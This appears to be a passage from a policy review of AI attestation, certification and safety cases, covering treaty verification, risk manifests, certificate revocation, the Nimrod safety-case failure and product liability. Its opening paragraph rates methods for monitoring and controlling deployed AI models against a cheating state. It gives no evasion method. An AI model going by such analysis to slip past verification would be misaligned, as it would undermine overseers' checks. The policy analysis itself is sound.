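Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling AI models in use. Fifteen already have commercial technology behind them, but Ansari judged none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself, the main adversary in a treaty. Ansari assigned the ratings alone, though a second person rerated seven methods and gave five of them the same rating. A treaty might still work, because inspectors could combine methods, but the result suggests that an agreement relying on attestation alone would be weakest against the parties with the most to gain from cheating.

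### Safeguards written into the texts

Many of the proposals include safeguards against misuse of their certificates. A common one is a statement of scope, such as the list of prohibited uses in a risk manifest. It works best if software enforces it. For example, a hospital's system could block the use of a model on children when the manifest records that nobody has validated it for them, so nurses don't have to remember the restriction.

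Wasi and colleagues also want continuing review, with certificates revoked when a system's performance in use departs from the certified figures. Their worked example has an issue date but no expiry date. An expiry date would help because the certificate would then lapse unless somebody renewed it, whereas revocation can fail, as it did for Nikon.

Independent custody means the company being examined doesn't control the standard. Seth and Sankarapu would have an outside body set the minimum thresholds, and Bicakci wanted the same for lists of approved software. Neither proposal settles who would pay such a body.

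A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) proposed it for advanced AI in *Safety cases for frontier AI*. The developer states a claim, for example that releasing a model will not help untrained people make a biological weapon. It then breaks the claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. The smaller claims might be that the model lacks some of the necessary knowledge and that its filters stop most attempts to get the rest. An attested test result would be one piece of evidence for these smaller claims, and a reviewer could see which parts of the argument it doesn't support.

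A safety case is a good format for keeping judgement in the process, but preparing one can become a formality. After a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. The people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the task as paperwork.

Liability gives companies a reason to care whether the underlying claim is true even when they have a certificate. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software put on the market after 9 December 2026. If a product breaches mandatory safety rules, a court will presume it was defective, but meeting a voluntary standard creates no opposite presumption. A provider could therefore benefit from the AI Act's presumption when dealing with a regulator and still lose a lawsuit brought by an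 injured patient. SB 813, a California bill that did not pass in 2025, would instead have rewarded certification by giving developers some protection against injury claims if a state-approved private body had certified their models. That could encourage more developers to seek certification, but it would also weaken their incentive to look for dangers the certifier had missed.

### Whether anyone has dropped an assessment

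Neither Seth and Sankarapu's inventory nor the proposals for manifests, receipts and proofs between agents contain a case of an AI regulator or buyer dropping an assessment because an attestation existed. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because finding such cases was not the purpose of any of these works, and an institution that stopped checking would be unlikely to announce it. The closest legal provision is the AI Act's option for biometric providers to assess themselves if they apply the standards, but it concerns paper certification and has not yet taken effect.

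Cryptographic attestation of AI models is very new. FlashProve is only a month old, so few institutions have had a chance to rely on such a proof. A regulator could make later research much easier by recording, for each approval, which assessments it carried out, and which it skipped and why.
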